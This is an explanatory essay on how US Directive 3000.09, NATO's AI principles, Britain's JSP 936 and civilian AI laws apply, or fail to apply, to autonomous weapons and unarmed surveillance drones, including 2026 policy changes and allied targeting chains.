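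Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

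Several groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks on an operator's watch
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on an operator's watch
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The exemption for defending remotely piloted vehicles would cover a Reaper carrying interceptors that picked out incoming missiles on their own. The operator must be able to stop such a system, but the definition concerns how it was designed, so a Reaper that had lost its link would presumably stay exempt even though nobody could supervise it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

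Outsiders do not know how often these reviews happen. Human Rights Watch (2023), which called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. Every weapon until then may have fitted an exemption, or the reviews may have been secret. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report every year on the autonomous weapons it approves. These duties apply only to the Pentagon, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA.

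### Three aircraft at the boundary

The directive does not apply to "unarmed platforms", however autonomous they are and whether a crew controls them from on board or from a distance. The previous version, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms", so the new wording extends the exclusion to crewed aircraft. The 2023 version also newly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This probably covers image-analysis software on the ground, unless the software is part of a weapon. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, annotated the new one for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. He described as slight the change in its statement of purpose, which now refers to armed platforms instead of "manned and unmanned platforms".

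A Global Hawk that only films is clearly excluded, even if its software chooses where to fly, decides what to photograph and discards pictures it rates uninteresting. The rules on clear controls and status feedback don't apply to it either, although the crew of the Global Hawk that crashed near Grand Forks in 2021 lost track of which instructions the aircraft was following. Other American rules do cover a Global Hawk that only films. It needs airworthiness approval, its crew must obey the laws of war, and the Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, cover non-combat uses too. But none of these rules gives senior officials the same power over its autonomy that they have over the autonomy of a weapon.

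The directive is harder to apply to an unarmed drone that points a laser at a lorry so that a bomb from another aircraft can follow the reflection. The drone carries no weapon, so the exclusion seems to cover it. The bomb may also be excluded, because the directive separately excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser guidance as an example. This second exclusion makes sense if a sensor operator chose the lorry and is holding the laser on it.

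However, if software on the drone chose the lorry and aimed the laser, nobody would be guiding the bomb manually. Unless the pilot who dropped it had also chosen the lorry, the drone and the bomb would together have selected and engaged a target without an operator. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon with all the equipment it needs to be self-sufficient. On that definition, the drone and bomb are best understood as one autonomous weapon, which would need senior review. The directive does not settle whether they count as one weapon, and the office that bought the drone could argue that it had bought only a camera and a laser.

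A Reaper carrying missiles on a surveillance flight is an armed platform even if its crew never fires. It is semi-autonomous because the crew selects every target, so it doesn't need senior review, but the rules on testing, training and controls apply. If an upgrade let it select its own targets, it would normally need both senior reviews. The status of a Reaper flying without missiles, like the one that crashed in the Black Sea in 2023, is less clear because the directive does not define "unarmed". The design rules must apply to the type of aircraft, since engineers cannot redesign a Reaper each time ground staff remove its missiles. A commander could still claim that the rules on use did not apply to a flight without missiles.

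### NATO's principles and Britain's JSP 936

In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy, which included six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Apart from lawfulness, the principles closely resemble those the Pentagon adopted in 2020. NATO kept them when it revised the strategy in July 2024, and added plans for a shared network for testing AI.

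NATO's AI principles apply to AI on unarmed drones as well as in missiles, but they are a political commitment and include no approval procedure. Each ally applies them to its own systems. NATO's Data and AI Review Board helps turn them into practical standards but cannot inspect or ban an ally's software.

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), an internal Ministry of Defence rulebook. It covers all defence AI, armed or unarmed, from development to use, and staff must follow the directions in its first part. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams must assess the ethical risks, and the most serious cases go to senior leaders or ministers. AI that searched for ships from an unarmed British drone would need such an assessment, while Directive 3000.09 would not apply to the same software on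 an unarmed American drone.

| | Directive 3000.09 | NATO's principles | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed surveillance drones | Excluded | Covered where they use AI | Covered where they use AI |
| Who approves | Three senior officials, twice, for most autonomous weapons | Each ally, for its own systems | Officers, officials or ministers, depending on the risk |
| Whom it binds | The Defense Department | Nobody legally; allies have made a political commitment | The Ministry of Defence and, through contracts, its suppliers |
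| Who checks | The department, which reports to Congress | Each ally, with advice from a NATO board | The ministry |

The last row shows the main weakness of all three. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards among the concerns about British military AI. The airworthiness authorities have shown that an internal assessor can be strict, but they have the power to ground an aircraft. An AI officer inside a project's own organisation may find it harder to stop the project.

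Rules for AI also don't cover fixed programs, such as the stored routes that drones follow when they lose their control link. A review of AI would probably not have examined the route that led a Reaper away from its airfield in May 2017.

### Where civilian AI laws stop

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could therefore apply if a coastguard borrowed a navy's ship-recognition software to look for smugglers.

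The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. An air force's surveillance flight is therefore likely to fall outside the convention, while an intelligence agency's flight might come under the national security clause. Both would still have to obey whatever human rights law and laws of war already applied to them.

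### American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved but did not announce a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This change would be a move from level 5 or lower to level 6 or 7 on Sheridan's scale. The doctrine also warns that fast wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

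These are predictions, and the doctrine does not cancel the directive's reviews. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

According to one passage directly relevant to surveillance drones, AI is expected to compare data about a target from several platforms to check whether the information is true. This would not help if all the reports came from a single detection. Some targeting experts hope that software will also compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. That would be a good use of automation because it could prevent a mistaken strike, not just speed up a correct one.

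In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may be late, or it may have revised the policy without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine. It would still have to notify Congress of an unpublished revision. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions. A useful update would specify when a drone that finds a target for another aircraft's weapon becomes part of that weapon.

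Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is reorganising how the armed forces buy and use drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a proposal. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January.

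Reports differ on whether a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. Vincent writes that it does. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command, but it was unclear whether the final law would include that provision.

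The reorganisation covers surveillance as well as weapons, and the Army plans to use it to speed up the fielding of autonomous systems for reconnaissance, surveillance and finding targets. Officials could therefore buy armed and unarmed drones through the same organisation, but only the armed ones would come under Directive 3000.09. The directive would need amending if the command gained its own buying powers, because it gives the main duties for designing and testing weapons to the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. Other combatant commands are responsible mainly for using weapons as approved.

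### Did Britain drop the human from the loop?

Around the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

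The policy's wording supports him. Since 2022 it has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which does not necessarily mean that a person chooses each target. Carns said that some British missiles could already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) then summarised the story as officials considering "lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets", but the policy wording that the Financial Times quoted contains no such requirement.

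In February the government had begun reviewing the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous military systems. An accident on 7 May then made Western officials more worried about autonomy. Two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit an oil facility in Latvia instead, and Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had caused the drones to lock on to the wrong site by themselves. If that is right, the accident is evidence against Carns's exception, because jamming is one of the main reasons for taking the human out of the loop.

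Britain has since changed government. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its AI ambitions. The government does not appear to have replaced the 2022 wording. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry could not tell whether strikes with more automation were killing more civilians or fewer.

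Britain's planned "digital targeting web", a set of networks linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons, would give surveillance drones a larger part in attacks. In a hypothetical example from POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, a ground radar detects a suspected tank. The system alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon in the area.

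In POST's example, the drone helps to identify the target, the network proposes a weapon, and a gun or another drone attacks. The 2022 policy concerns weapons that do all three, so it might not cover any of these machines unless the ministry treated the whole targeting web as one weapon. JSP 936 would still cover the AI in each part. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* says the web's success depends on aligning organisations and building trust as well as on technology. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the ministry chose 26 companies in January 2026 to develop decision software, and that critics expect faster targeting to cause more civilian casualties.

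### Human control, judgment or command

POST describes British policy as "meaningful human control", although the ministry's own phrase is "context-appropriate human involvement". Governments and campaigners have argued over such phrases for years because each one requires people to do something different before an attack.

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want meaningful human control, by which they usually mean that a person understands the weapon and its surroundings, has enough time and information to decide on a particular attack, can stop it, and is accountable for the result. They would ban weapons that people cannot use in this way. The laws of war partly support them by requiring planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that the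 rules protecting civilians require human judgement. Opponents reply that a pilot already gives up control of a homing missile when he fires it, and that accurate software may kill fewer civilians than a tired operator.

The American government prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Its diplomats argued in Geneva in 2018 that an operator could control a weapon closely and still use poor judgment, or could exercise good judgment and leave a machine to carry out the decision. They were right about the limits of "control", but American policy requires "appropriate" judgment, which lets the Pentagon decide how much is enough. As weapons get faster, the required judgment could shrink to a decision to switch the system on.

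Supporters of human command focus on the officer in charge, who sets the aim, the area and the limits and remains responsible for what happens. Subordinates or machines may choose individual targets within those limits. Armies have long delegated decisions to people in this way, and the American doctrine's wording on commanders' responsibility fits this approach. But targeting software, unlike a lieutenant, may be unable to question an order or notice that it no longer makes sense, so the commander could be formally responsible for a mistake he had no means of foreseeing.

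Suppose a drone's link is too weak for video, so the drone sends only the word "tank" and a position. An officer orders a strike a minute later. He exercised command, because he gave the order within his authority. Whether he exercised appropriate judgment depends on what else he knew and how reliable the software was. On most definitions he lacked meaningful control, because he could not check what the camera had seen. Now suppose the software was trained to report only vehicles, so it did not report children playing beside the tank. All these standards apply to the officer's decision to strike, but official rules on what an unarmed drone's software must report to him are hard to find.

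International talks have not settled the dispute. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter that cites Politico, reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states wanted new law, but Russia blocked the mandate. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty, and two EU diplomats said that Britain and Japan had resisted one. The conference agreed only to work by consensus on a text that may not be binding, with 2028 as the target date. Even a binding treaty might have left out unarmed surveillance drones, because the UN describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target.

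### One surveillance chain, several sets of rules

When allies share surveillance, each state generally applies its own policies to its own people, aircraft and software. Suppose NATO's unarmed Phoenix tracks a column of vehicles, British software labels one of them a missile launcher, and an American officer orders a guided missile strike on it. NATO's principles apply to any AI that processes the radar data. The British software needs an assessment under JSP 936. Directive 3000.09 covers the missile as a semi-autonomous weapon because the officer selected the target.

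Each part could pass its own test without anyone testing the combination. The British team might assume that an American analyst would check the label against a picture, while the American officer might assume that a British analyst already had. Neither assumption would break a rule, but together they could lead to a strike on a vehicle nobody had looked at.

Legal reviews of weapons may not examine an unarmed drone's targeting software together with the weapon that relies on it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including Britain, to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. Targeting software may count as a means or method of warfare, though states disagree on how far the duty extends. Each state reviews what it develops or acquires itself, so British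 lawyers might examine software that labels targets without seeing the American missile fired at those targets or the procedure for firing it.

An ally with stricter rules can attach a caveat to its data. Britain could share its labels on condition that a person compares each one with an image before any attack. The condition would have to appear beside the label on the American officer's screen, because the officer may not know that British software produced the label. To check that the United States had met the condition, Britain would also need a record of who made each comparison. If the United States refused these terms, Britain could withhold the labels, though the United States could still carry out the strike.

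In a NATO operation, the allies could set a common minimum standard in the rules of engagement, which the North Atlantic Council approves by consensus. The rules could specify who must see the image, how old it may be, and what happens if the drone can send only a label, not the image. They would apply to the operation's surveillance as well as its weapons, whichever state supplied them, but not to a separate American operation that used the same images.
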